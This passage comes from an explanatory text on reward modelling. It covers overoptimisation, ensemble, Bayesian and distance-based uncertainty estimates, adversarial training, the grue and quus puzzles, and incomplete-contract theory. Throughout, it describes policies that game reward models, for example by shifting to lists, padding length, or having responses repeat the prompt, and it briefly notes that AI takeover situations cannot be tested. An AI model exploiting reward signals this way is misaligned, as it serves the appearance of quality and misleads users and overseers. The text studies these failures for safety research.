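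Part of the problem is that criteria overlap. If two criteria express the same requirement and each is independently removed 50% of the time, both are removed only 25% of the time, so the template usually still earns a reward. Removing similar criteria together raises the chance of losing both to 50%, and in the experiments it improved gold scores further for both subjects and every policy size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a policy's answers made the decline worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that this puts more pressure on the criteria the policy is already learning to exploit.

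In medicine, the peak scores were so close that stopping near step 240 would have worked about as well as the remedy. But to know when to stop, the developers would have needed the stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much to use as the training judge. For an outcome that no available judge can assess reliably, they would have no gold score for deciding when to stop.

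## Whether ensembles and other uncertainty measures notice unfamiliar outcomes

A cautious system needs an uncertainty estimate that rises when few ratings are relevant to an outcome. If the estimate were reliable, developers could use it to decide when to lower the outcome's score, ask an evaluator or stop training, even without a better judge to check the score. Most attempts to compute this estimate use ensembles, Bayesian approximations or measures of distance from familiar outcomes.

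### How the estimates work

An ensemble is a group of reward models that developers train separately. Members can start from different random weights, see the ratings in a different order or train on different samples of them. Every member fits the ratings, so they should agree on outcomes whose scores the ratings determine but may disagree on others. Developers usually take the average as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Training several complete networks takes a lot of compute, so many projects share one pretrained language model and vary only a small output layer or a limited set of added weights, as *RewardUQ* (2026) notes in its comparison of uncertainty methods.

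The models in an ensemble also need a common zero point for their scores. Suppose one model scores two answers to a prompt 5 and 4, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both models score the first answer one point higher than the second, yet their scores for the first answer have a standard deviation of 2. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each rated pair towards a sum of zero, which would move both models' scores towards 0.5 and −0.5. This sets the zero point only for prompts like the rated ones, so on a very different prompt some of the disagreement may still come from differences in the models' zero points.

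Bayesian methods keep one network and estimate which other weights would have fitted the ratings almost as well. A common version, the Laplace approximation, starts from an ordinarily trained network and measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. It represents the plausible weights as a bell curve that is wide in directions where the fit hardly changes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this method to an output layer of about 512 weights on top of a frozen language model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds uncertainty about the final weights into the reward model itself.

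In the accuracy-and-tone example, the ratings determine the sum of the two weights but not the difference between them. The bell curve would be narrow for the sum and wide for the difference, so the confident, inaccurate answer would rightly get a wide range of possible scores. But this works only if the frozen network represents accuracy and tone as separate features. If it has a single feature that mixes them, the ratings determine that feature's weight precisely, and the method reports little uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly criticize methods that calculate a range of plausible rewards from the ratings, because these methods account for the limited number of ratings but not for uncertainty about the features the network learned in pretraining.

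A Bayesian estimate isn't automatically cautious either. Hahami and colleagues derive their optimistic formula from a standard Bayesian calculation, which averages e^(r/β) over the plausible scores and so gives the highest scores the most weight.

Distance-based methods measure how far a network's internal representation of an outcome lies from its representations of familiar ones. *probly* (2026) describes one called SNGP (spectral-normalizing Gaussian process). It limits how much the network's layers can stretch distances, so that distances between internal representations roughly match distances between inputs. It also replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training examples. Such a method should assign high uncertainty to random characters or an unknown language, but it may not do so for a false sentence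 in an ordinary style, because that sentence lies close to many rated ones.

Some reward models output a variance along with the score. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), that variance represents ambiguity in the human data, whereas a Bayesian model's spread represents the model's own uncertainty. The variance therefore usually doesn't show whether an outcome is unfamiliar to the model.

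An estimate of epistemic uncertainty turns a single preference probability into a range. Suppose a reward model scores one answer 2, give or take 0.5, and another 1, give or take 0.2. The difference is between 0.3 and 1.7, so the Bradley-Terry probability that the first answer is preferred is between 57% and 85%, not exactly 73%. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the two score ranges don't overlap, as here, and counts how many confident predictions are right and how many are wrong. The number wrong is more important for a cautious system, because it will act on those predictions.

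### Ensembles built on one language model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether an ensemble could be used to choose which summaries people should compare. They used comparisons of Reddit summaries that OpenAI had collected. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, and was trained on its own random sample of the ratings. Gleave and Irving repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and added the human rating for the one the ensemble predicted would be most informative, until they had 4,096 ratings.

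Choosing the pairs on which the ensemble members disagreed most did not produce a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing pairs at random, and neither did choosing the pairs with a predicted preference closest to 50%. Gleave and Irving suspect that the second rule favours pairs on which people disagree, and that the model learns less from their noisy ratings.

A good uncertainty estimate can fail to help if the rule for using it is poor, so the researchers also tested the estimate directly. They trained a reward model on all the human ratings and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. Then they trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and checked whether the members disagreed most where their predictions were furthest from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of 3 and 0.36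 for an ensemble of 42, so even the larger ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. This is possible because calibration is measured over groups of predictions. A model that gives 70% confidence to every comparison and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which comparisons it gets wrong.

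Gleave and Irving blame the pretrained language model that the ensemble members share. Fine-tuning changes a pretrained network only a little, so the members remain similar and tend to make the same mistakes. Christiano and colleagues had trained their networks from scratch, and choosing queries by disagreement helped in about three quarters of their tasks. But those tasks involved robots and video games, which differ from summarization in many other ways, so pretraining may not explain the different results. Summarization is also a narrow task, and Gleave and Irving acknowledge that random selection may be hard to beat on it. Extrapolating from their results, they suggest that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough.

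Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported large gains from ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed Gao and colleagues' method, in which a large gold model supplies the preferences and checks the results. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among evaluators. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. The researchers scored responses by the members' average, by the lowest score, or by the average minus a multiple of the variance.

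In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when some labels were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in these tests, but the plain average did when some labels were wrong.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A penalty strength of 0.01 was enough with an ensemble, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

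These results contradict the earlier ones less directly than they seem to, because the two studies tested different things. Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement predicts error across ordinary comparisons, while Coste and colleagues tested whether penalizing disagreement improves the outcome of a search. Even a weak signal may be enough to improve a search if it excludes the worst of the overrated responses. Coste and colleagues also had the policy search for responses with high ensemble scores, as it would in practice, and the gold model scored the results, so the test cases weren't selected by disagreement.

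Their labels may have made the task easier, though. Randomly reversed labels add noise but don't favour any particular kind of answer. A systematic preference among evaluators, such as one for long answers, is different because every member of the ensemble can learn it.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the pretraining. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which controlled the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful answers, learned from human ratings. The third task was writing summaries of news articles that are factually consistent with the articles, and its reward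 models learned from labelled examples of whether one text supports another.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on familiar data, with the standard deviation across the 25 models.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful answers | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

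These figures alone would give a developer no reason to prefer one of the 25 to another. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time on both Reddit summaries and helpful answers, at every size. (Two models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time.) Disagreement within the ensembles also increased as reinforcement learning changed the policy's responses, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

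The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. When one reward model scored a response highest, models from the same pretraining run also tended to score it highly, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower. This supports Gleave and Irving's explanation of their result. An ensemble that shares one pretrained network is likely to understate its uncertainty about the responses a search finds.

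For best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the researchers measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original policy. With the largest of the 25-model sets, the results were:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average of five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |
| Average of five models from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
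| One model, averaged over the models | 85.3% |

The ensemble's advantage here is modest, and more than half of it comes from diverse pretraining. Using a more cautious rule instead of averaging usually made little difference.

The larger reward model was trained on the same ratings as the smaller ones, so it could make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also evaluated the results with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those ratings. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' results above those of single models. But in reinforcement learning, its evaluations showed more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, so the larger reward model had apparently failed to detect some of the decline.

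The researchers found several habits in the optimised policies' responses that the ensembles had not prevented. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% for the policies trained on three of the five ensemble members and for the policy trained on the whole ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. In the factual task, summaries became shorter and left out more numbers, because making fewer claims reduces the chance of an error.

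The ratings gave little reason for such a large shift towards lists, and the ensemble members' agreement didn't reveal it. A list isn't always worse than a paragraph, so the share of lists doesn't measure how much quality was lost. Evaluators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimisation greatly exaggerated those preferences. But the evaluators showed no clear preference for lists, so the members may have shared that tendency because they had similar networks, pretraining text and ratings.

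### Why shared errors go unnoticed

Suppose all three members of an ensemble rely on tone and score a bad, confident answer 9, 10 and 11. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 0.8, so subtracting one standard deviation as a precaution gives 9.2. The system would still choose this answer over a familiar one that all three score 4. It would do the same if it used the lowest score, which is 9. To reject the bad answer, it would have to subtract more than seven standard deviations, and a rule that strict would also reject almost any new answer on which the members differed slightly more.

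Each ensemble member's error has a part that all the members share and a part of its own. Averaging cancels much of the individual part but none of the shared part, and the spread between members reflects only the individual part. If the shared errors have a standard deviation of 3, the individual errors have one of 1, and the two are independent, the average of five members has a typical error of about 3.03, but the spread between them is only about 1. With a hundred members, the spread can be estimated more precisely, but it is still about 1, while the typical error of the average is still 3.00.

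Penalising disagreement also changes which mistakes a policy learns to exploit. A response loses points if only one member of the ensemble overrates it, but keeps its full score if they all do. As the ensemble removes more individual mistakes, shared ones make up more of the high-scoring mistakes that remain.

Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for cases that are hard to classify but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extend the same pattern. They warn that other methods may fail in the same way if they ignore distance from the training data. One such method is Monte Carlo dropout, which scores a response several times with parts of the network randomly switched off. They recommend methods that directly represent distance from the rated data.

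### Outliers in a compressed representation

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines a measure of distance with a change to the reward model. Its model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training rewards the model for predicting people's preferences from those numbers and penalises it for keeping information about the response that doesn't help with those predictions.

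The researchers then record where responses from the starting policy lie in this compressed representation. For a new response s, they calculate its Mahalanobis distance, which measures departures in units of the usual variation:

D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

Here μ is the average position of the starting policy's responses, and the matrix Σ describes how they vary. As in Zhu and colleagues' penalty, departures from μ increase D more in directions where the data vary little. During reinforcement learning, the system subtracts a multiple of D from the reward. It can also flag a response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses would have a D that large, and developers can stop training when the share of outliers rises.

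Miao and colleagues tested this with four language models and fifteen datasets. After reinforcement learning, they used GPT-4 to label responses that showed common signs of exploiting the reward model, such as excessive repetition or caution. These responses were much further from the starting policy's responses than the other optimised responses were. The labels did not depend on the distance measure, so this is better evidence than a test on cases the measure had picked out.

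The measure also improved the trained policies, though much of the gain came from the compression. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4 compared answers from policies based on Llama 2. The policy trained on InfoRM with the distance penalty beat one trained on an ensemble's lowest score 38.1% of the time and lost 21.8%, and the rest were ties. InfoRM without the penalty did nearly as well against the same ensemble, winning 37.5% and losing 23.8%. In a direct comparison of the two InfoRM policies on AlpacaFarm, the one with the penalty won 28.6% of the time and lost 27.6%. The penalty helped more on prompts that test harmlessness, where the policy with it won 39.2% and lost 16.3%.

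The outliers did not stand out in an ordinary reward model's representation, so the result depends on how the model compresses responses. A model that discards everything irrelevant to familiar preferences might also discard the feature that makes a new outcome dangerous. GPT-4 checked for known kinds of exploitation, so the experiments can't show whether the distance would also rise for kinds it didn't detect.

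D measures distance from the starting policy's responses, not from the rated outcomes. It can therefore be low for an answer in a subject that no evaluator has rated, as long as the answer resembles the policy's usual writing. An answer that is unusual for the policy can also lose points even if it is similar to thousands of rated answers from other models.

### Training on disagreements

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement to find new training examples. They train a policy to write responses that one reward model, the target, scores above average for the prompt but a second model scores very low. They keep the responses with unusually large disagreement and add about 1,000 of them to the training data. They pair each one with an ordinary response and label it as the worse of the two, without asking a person, then train a new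 reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful examples.

The search worked on large, highly ranked reward models. Four evaluators judged 50 samples for each method without knowing which method produced them. They agreed that the discovered response was worse than the alternative for 100% of the samples from a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% from a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% from a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model could reward nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the larger one rewarded text without punctuation.

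Retraining on such cases made reinforcement learning more stable. In experiments with human ratings, the policy stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In experiments with a gold model, the method did at least as well as the ensembles, but it hardly raised the policy's best quality. The procedure takes about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

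Unlike InfoRM's test cases, these unfamiliar responses were not independent of the method, because it used disagreement to select them. The later policy training is a fairer test, because separate judges assessed the new policy's own responses.

Bukharin and colleagues also measured the correlation between disagreement and the gold reward. For ordinary responses it was −0.05, so disagreement provided almost no information about which response was better. For responses from the search it was −0.70. But the search kept the target's score high, so a large disagreement generally meant that the second model had scored the response low. The stronger correlation may mostly reflect the second model being right about those responses. It doesn't show that disagreement would be equally informative about unfamiliar responses from another source.

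Mistakes found in one reward model transferred only weakly to others, or not at all, so comparing models can reveal them. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss responses that all the reward models overrate. It could also do harm if the second model underrated a good but unusual response, because the new training data would then mark that response as bad.

### Tests of Bayesian and distance-aware reward models

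More recent work tests whether uncertainty can identify cases that need a better judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) adds SNGP to a reward model and sends its most uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before giving a verdict. For a given number of requests to DeepSeek-R1, this gave better results than sending comparisons at random. Some of the tests used existing benchmarks, so their cases were independent of the uncertainty measure. The result shows that distance-aware uncertainty is useful when a stronger judge is available, but the method can beat random selection and still miss many large errors.

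The gap between two scores is a poor substitute for an uncertainty estimate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studied language models acting as judges and compared, on 500 prompts, ways of choosing which prompts to send to a more reliable judge. Choosing the prompts with the smallest score gaps achieved only 5% of the best possible gain. A small gap may mean that the judge is unsure, but it may also mean that the responses are about equally good, in which case a second opinion is of little use. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval with each score and choosing the prompts with the widest intervals achieved 26%.

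*RewardUQ* compares ensembles with Laplace approximations on the same terms, using labelled comparisons rather than cases the uncertainty methods themselves found. It concludes that the network's size and starting model matter most, and that most earlier projects would probably have done better starting from a model already tuned for judging responses instead of a general pretrained one.

This advice may conflict with the lesson from the 25-model experiments. Starting every member from the same successful reward model could make the ensemble more accurate and improve its estimates on labelled comparisons, but it could also give every member the same hidden mistakes. Fixed comparisons would rarely include the responses that expose those mistakes, so a developer would have to train a policy against the ensemble to find out whether its members share them.

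### Unfamiliar outcomes that are good

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar outcomes couldn't separate the good ones from the bad. It would flag both a string of random characters and a correct proof that used an entirely new method. Distance from the training data and disagreement among ensemble members can show that a score has little support, but not what the score should be.

Bukharin and colleagues argue that responses far from the rated ones are likely to be poor, because they differ from the expert answers in the training data. This is often reasonable for a chatbot, since there are many more ways to write nonsense than to write a good answer in a new form. But it is an assumption about where the responses come from, and measuring uncertainty cannot confirm it.

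Penalising unfamiliar responses can do harm even when a detector recognises them accurately, because some of them may be good. Suppose a detector flags 100 responses and the system replaces each with a familiar alternative. Replacing a bad response gains 1 point, and replacing a good one loses 10. If 5 of the 100 are good, the system gains 95 points and loses 50, for a net gain of 45. If 20 are good, it gains 80 and loses 200, for a net loss of 120, although the detector is just as accurate at recognising unfamiliar responses.

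Familiar responses can also be wrong. Disagreement is almost uncorrelated with quality on ordinary responses, so agreement doesn't indicate a good answer.

These limits matter less if a flagged response gets a new judgment instead of a lower score. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* suggests sending the most uncertain responses to human evaluators as well as to a language model, but neither would see the responses that the reward model judged confidently but wrongly.

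## What a reward model can be said to know about an unseen outcome

People who say that a reward model knows how good an unseen outcome is may mean only that its score is correct. They may instead mean that its scores for such outcomes are reliably correct, because the model responds to whatever makes the outcomes good. Or they may mean that the ratings determine the correct score, so that any other score would conflict with them. A score can be correct even if the model is unreliable and the ratings are consistent with other scores.

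Suppose evaluators compared answers to history questions, and in every pair the better answer was more accurate, longer and contained more dates. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to score longer answers higher. It then scores two proofs of a new theorem. The longer proof is valid, while the shorter one has a gap but gives the year of an earlier result. The model correctly ranks the valid proof higher. But padding the faulty proof until it was longer would reverse the ranking, so the model isn't reliable. The ratings didn't determine the ranking either, because a model that had learned to count dates would have fitted them equally well and ranked the faulty proof higher.

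A reward model can also be reliable when the ratings don't determine how an outcome should be valued. If a network had learned from textbooks what makes a proof valid, it might rank proofs well even though the history ratings never tested that ability.

Different evidence is relevant to each claim. A test with known answers measures how often scores are correct, and changing one feature at a time helps to show whether they are correct for the right reason. Neither test shows that the ratings determined a score, because other models may fit the same ratings but give different scores, as in Skalse and colleagues' work on partial identifiability.

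### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that any finite record of cases supports incompatible predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains his argument with emeralds. Every emerald examined before some time t has been green, which seems to support the prediction that the next one will be green. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if it was examined before t and is green, or if it was not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. If each case supports every generalisation it fits, the record supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as much as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the next one first examined after t will be blue.

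The same construction works for ratings. Suppose evaluators have always preferred honest answers to flattering ones. Their ratings fit the rule "honest answers are better". They also fit the rule "honest answers are better if evaluators rated them by the end of 2026, and flattering answers are better otherwise". More ratings before the end of 2026 would support both rules equally.

Goodman concluded that only some regularities are worth extending to new cases. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that every man there is. Ratings can contain both kinds of regularity. The preferred answers may have admitted uncertainty where the evidence was thin, and they may also have used British spelling because of who wrote that batch. Counting how often each pattern occurs doesn't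 show which one to extend to unrated outcomes.

Whether "grue" or "green" has a time in its definition depends on the language one starts with. For an English speaker, it is "grue". But suppose "bleen" describes things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so for that person the definition of "green" would include a time.

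A reward model usually can't learn the rule about the end of 2026, because its input includes the prompt and response but not the date of the rating. But it can respond to other properties that separate rated outcomes from unrated ones, such as a length that no rated answer reached.

### What the evaluators meant

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein raises a different problem, about what people meant in the past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains it with an arithmetic example. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you always meant "quus", a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. Your past calculations fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

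The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 and that you remember the past perfectly, but questions whether your word "plus" referred to addition. To answer the sceptic, you would need a fact that showed why you ought to say 125, not just one that predicted you would.

Suppose no conversation the evaluators rated had as many as 57 messages, and they say they were rewarding honesty. A sceptic could say they were rewarding "quonesty", which means honesty in conversations shorter than 57 messages and flattery in all others. Developers can ask the evaluators to rate a conversation with 68 messages, just as someone can look at the next emerald to see its colour. But if the evaluators prefer the flattering answer, the new rating doesn't show whether they made a mistake, changed their standard, or applied a standard that always had this exception.

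One might answer that the evaluators meant whatever they were disposed to say about the new case. This would suit reward models well, since they learn to predict evaluators' choices, but *Rule following*, a lecture handout, lists three objections to such answers. First, people's dispositions cover only a finite number of cases. Second, people have no dispositions towards sufficiently large numbers. Similarly, no one is disposed to give any particular verdict on a proof too long to read in a lifetime. Third, if dispositions fix the rule, no one can ever break it by mistake. For example, students in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved programs that didn't work, and those programs would count as good if the students' dispositions defined a good program.

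The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein relies on a community. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can properly say that someone means green by "green" if their use of the word agrees with ours in enough cases. Developers do something similar when they check whether evaluators agree with one another and whether the reward model agrees with them. They can't do this for an outcome that no one has judged, because there are no human verdicts to compare.

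Looking inside the network doesn't avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* treats Kripke's arguments as applying to anything with content, whether or not it is mental. If researchers test only short conversations and find an internal signal that matches honesty in all of them, the signal also matches quonesty in all of them.

These puzzles apply to people and scientific theories as much as to reward models, so they aren't a special reason to distrust reward models. People still expect emeralds to stay green despite the puzzles. But the puzzles do show that fitting the ratings, however many there are, is not enough reason to trust one way of extending them to unrated outcomes over another.

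### Reasons to favour one extension

Plus is simpler than quus, which is the obvious reason to prefer it, but how simple a rule is depends on how the learner represents the problem. In the accuracy-and-tone example, rescaling one feature changed the rule that training produced.

The simplest extension can also be wrong. In Gao and colleagues' example of answer length, the reward model extended a straight line, but the correct rule changed direction exactly where the ratings stopped, as a grue-like rule would.

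Shared human concepts offer a stronger reason. Goodman's own solution was to favour entrenched words, which are those people have often used successfully in earlier predictions. A language model trained on human writing has processed "green" far more often than "grue", so its inductive bias probably favours the same concepts. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that entrenchment doesn't solve the riddle. Even if it does, it helps little when two well-established concepts fit the same ratings, which is the more realistic problem for reward models. In Clymer and colleagues' GENIES tests, for example, the competing concepts were following instructions and sounding like an agreeable person.

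To show that a network's inductive bias picks the right extension, developers would need to find outcomes on which the plausible extensions disagree, record the model's scores before anyone judged those outcomes, and compare the scores with the verdicts of competent judges. They could also edit one feature of an outcome at a time. A real law supports claims about what would happen in other circumstances, such as that this spoon would conduct electricity if it were copper. Similarly, if a reward model tracks validity, repairing the gap in a proof should raise the proof's score, and adding padding shouldn't.

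Goodman would probably not have demanded more than this. He thought people justify rules of inference by adjusting the rules and their judgments about particular inferences until the two fit, and that no deeper justification is available. By this standard, success in the tests by analogy that Clymer and colleagues propose is a legitimate reason to trust a reward model on a similar shift. Some shifts are impossible to test. In an extreme example, developers cannot test an AI system's safety in the situations where it could take over (simonskade, in *[Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*).

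### Fixing payoffs without describing products

Economists have studied a similar problem with contracts. Two firms that plan to trade often can't describe every product their research might lead to, just as evaluators can't rate every outcome. If a contract can determine what each firm will gain without describing the product, perhaps ratings can also determine the value of outcomes no one has rated.

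Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, proved the irrelevance theorem. If the parties to a contract can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs, then under certain conditions they can do as well as if they could fully describe the physical possibilities. Other obstacles remain, such as facts that a court can't verify.

The contract in Maskin and Tirole's proof refers to future options by number. For example, the parties might agree to carry out option 1 if options 1, 2 and 3 turn out to be worth 10, 4 and 0. When the real options become known, the parties use a "deciphering key" to match each number to an actual product. The difficulty is getting them to do this honestly.

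In a very simple case, one good will be worth v to the buyer and the rest nothing, but no one knows beforehand which good it will be. The contract lets the seller describe a good later, and the buyer can accept it and pay v or reject it and pay nothing, so the seller makes a sale only by offering the right good.

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives a fuller example. A seller and a buyer sign a contract before either knows what the product will be like. The seller then pays for research that raises the product's value to the buyer, v, and the buyer pays to develop a component that lowers the seller's production cost, c. Both learn v and c before production starts, but a court can't verify either. The contract sets out four steps.

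1. The seller announces the cost, and the buyer announces the value.
2. The seller may challenge the buyer's figure. The buyer then pays the seller a fine f and chooses between two deals that the seller proposes. The seller has to design them so that a buyer who had told the truth would prefer deal A. If the buyer chooses deal B, the challenge succeeds. If the buyer chooses deal A, the challenge fails and the seller pays a fine of 2f. The chosen deal goes ahead either way.
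3. If the seller doesn't challenge, the buyer may challenge the seller's figure in the same way.
4. If no one challenges, they trade at a price equal to the announced value plus the announced cost plus a constant k, which they agreed at the start.

Suppose v is 10, c is 3 and k is −6, so honest announcements give a price of 7. The buyer could try to lower the price to 3 by announcing a value of 6. The seller would then challenge by offering a choice between no trade (deal A) and buying at 8 (deal B). A buyer who valued the product at 6 would choose no trade, since buying would lose 2. The real buyer gains 2 from deal B, so they choose it and reveal the lie. If f is 20, the buyer loses 18 overall, compared with a gain of 3 from honest trade.

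The seller has no reason to challenge an honest buyer. Deal A would have to be better for a buyer with a value of 10, so the honest buyer would choose it, and the seller would receive a fine of 20 but pay one of 40.

The price formula also leads both sides to invest the efficient amount, although the contract never describes the product. If research raises the value by 1, the price rises by 1, so the seller gets the whole benefit. If the component lowers the cost by 1, the price falls by 1, so the buyer gets the whole benefit.

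The fine for a failed challenge can't go to the other party. If the buyer received the 40, a lying buyer could profit by choosing deal A. But if the money goes to an outsider, the two parties would rather renegotiate and share it. To prevent this, Maskin replaces the fine with a gamble in which the seller either pays the buyer a large sum or receives the same sum, with equal probability. The buyer's average gain is zero, so the buyer has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. A seller who dislikes risk will still avoid false challenges if the sum is large enough.

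### What the theorem requires

The parties to a contract must be able to forecast the probabilities of their payoffs. Maskin concedes that in reality this "may well be too much to expect". Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, describe a case where expecting it is reasonable. A commuter with a good estimate of how long each route to work takes doesn't need to think of every possible cause of delay. A long record of journeys could provide that estimate, but there is no such record for an unprecedented outcome. Dekel and colleagues doubt the assumption that people can correctly anticipate the payoffs of events they haven't foreseen, but they suspect that dropping it would change little in the theory of contracts.

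The parties must also know the actual payoffs when they trade. In the example, the buyer can't get away with announcing 6 because the seller knows that the value is 10. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) studied the earlier procedure that inspired Maskin's and found that it no longer produces even approximately truthful announcements if the parties' shared knowledge is very slightly imperfect. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) replies that this result covers a very broad class of imperfections, and that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does. Evaluators who disagree about which of two summaries is better are much further from shared knowledge than parties whose knowledge is only slightly imperfect.

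Maskin and Tirole conjectured that the theorem would still hold if the parties had different information by the time they traded. A later proof confirmed this for parties who have the same information when they sign the contract. If their information differs at both stages, being unable to describe the outcomes can matter. The extension shows that descriptions would not have helped, but it doesn't make Maskin's procedure robust, because private information may still prevent the parties from reaching the best result.

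Another condition is that the contract doesn't need to depend on details that don't affect anyone's payoff. Maskin and Tirole give the example of a worker who makes a widget. Hard work makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The widget comes out blue if the worker tried hard and red otherwise, and no one cares about the colour. A contract that mentioned colour could protect the worker from bad luck by paying for every blue widget. If no one foresaw the colours, the contract can't describe them, so pay has to depend on quality and a worker who tried hard can lose money by chance.

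### Prediction instead of later knowledge

The theorem shows how to get honest reports from people who know the value of what they are trading. Under the contract, the parties say which outcome is worth 10 and which is worth 0 after they have seen the real options. A reward model has to predict those values before anyone has judged the outcomes, using ratings of other outcomes.

Knowing the probabilities of the payoffs isn't enough to value a particular unseen outcome. Suppose developers correctly expect one in ten new outcomes to be worth 10 and the rest to be worth 0. Knowing that the average is 1 doesn't help the model identify which outcome is worth 10. If it gives 10 to the wrong one, there is no informed seller to challenge the score. A second reward model could correct it only with better information about that outcome, and models trained on the same ratings may share the mistake.

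The theorem therefore doesn't support extrapolating scores before anyone has judged the outcome. An accurate prediction would serve the same purpose as the parties' later knowledge, but the theorem doesn't show that a reward model's prediction is accurate.

The theorem gives some support to collecting ratings after a new outcome appears. If evaluators can recognise the outcome's value then, and have reason to report it honestly, developers may lose little by not having described it earlier. But Maskin's parties learn the value before the seller makes and delivers the product, while they can still choose another deal. Rating a finished draft before sending it is similar, but a rating collected after a patient has followed bad advice comes too late to change the choice.

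Later judgment may not have to be exhaustive. Maskin and Tirole also describe a shorter procedure in which one party proposes a single action and the other accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full process. Both can foresee how the full process would end, so the proposer offers an acceptable action and the full process never runs. Occasional checks by evaluators might have a similar effect on a policy, but only if training makes the policy respond to the possibility of a check and the evaluators can recognise a bad outcome when they see one.

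The theorem supports neither approach if evaluators can't tell how good an outcome is even after it appears, as with a proof that none of them can follow. It also assumes that each party has a definite payoff to learn, whereas people may have no settled values for an unprecedented outcome. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare matters that a contract can't cover, because no one can describe or verify them, to learning problems that no known technique can solve.

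A reward model also can't respond to anything missing from its input. Dekel and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to buy an umbrella, save money or invest it in Haiti. This person has considered the weather but not the chance of a revolution. When it rains, the umbrella is worth 5. The investment is worth 10 if there is no revolution and −100 if there is one. A reward model whose input describes only the weather has to give the investment the same score whether or not there is a revolution.

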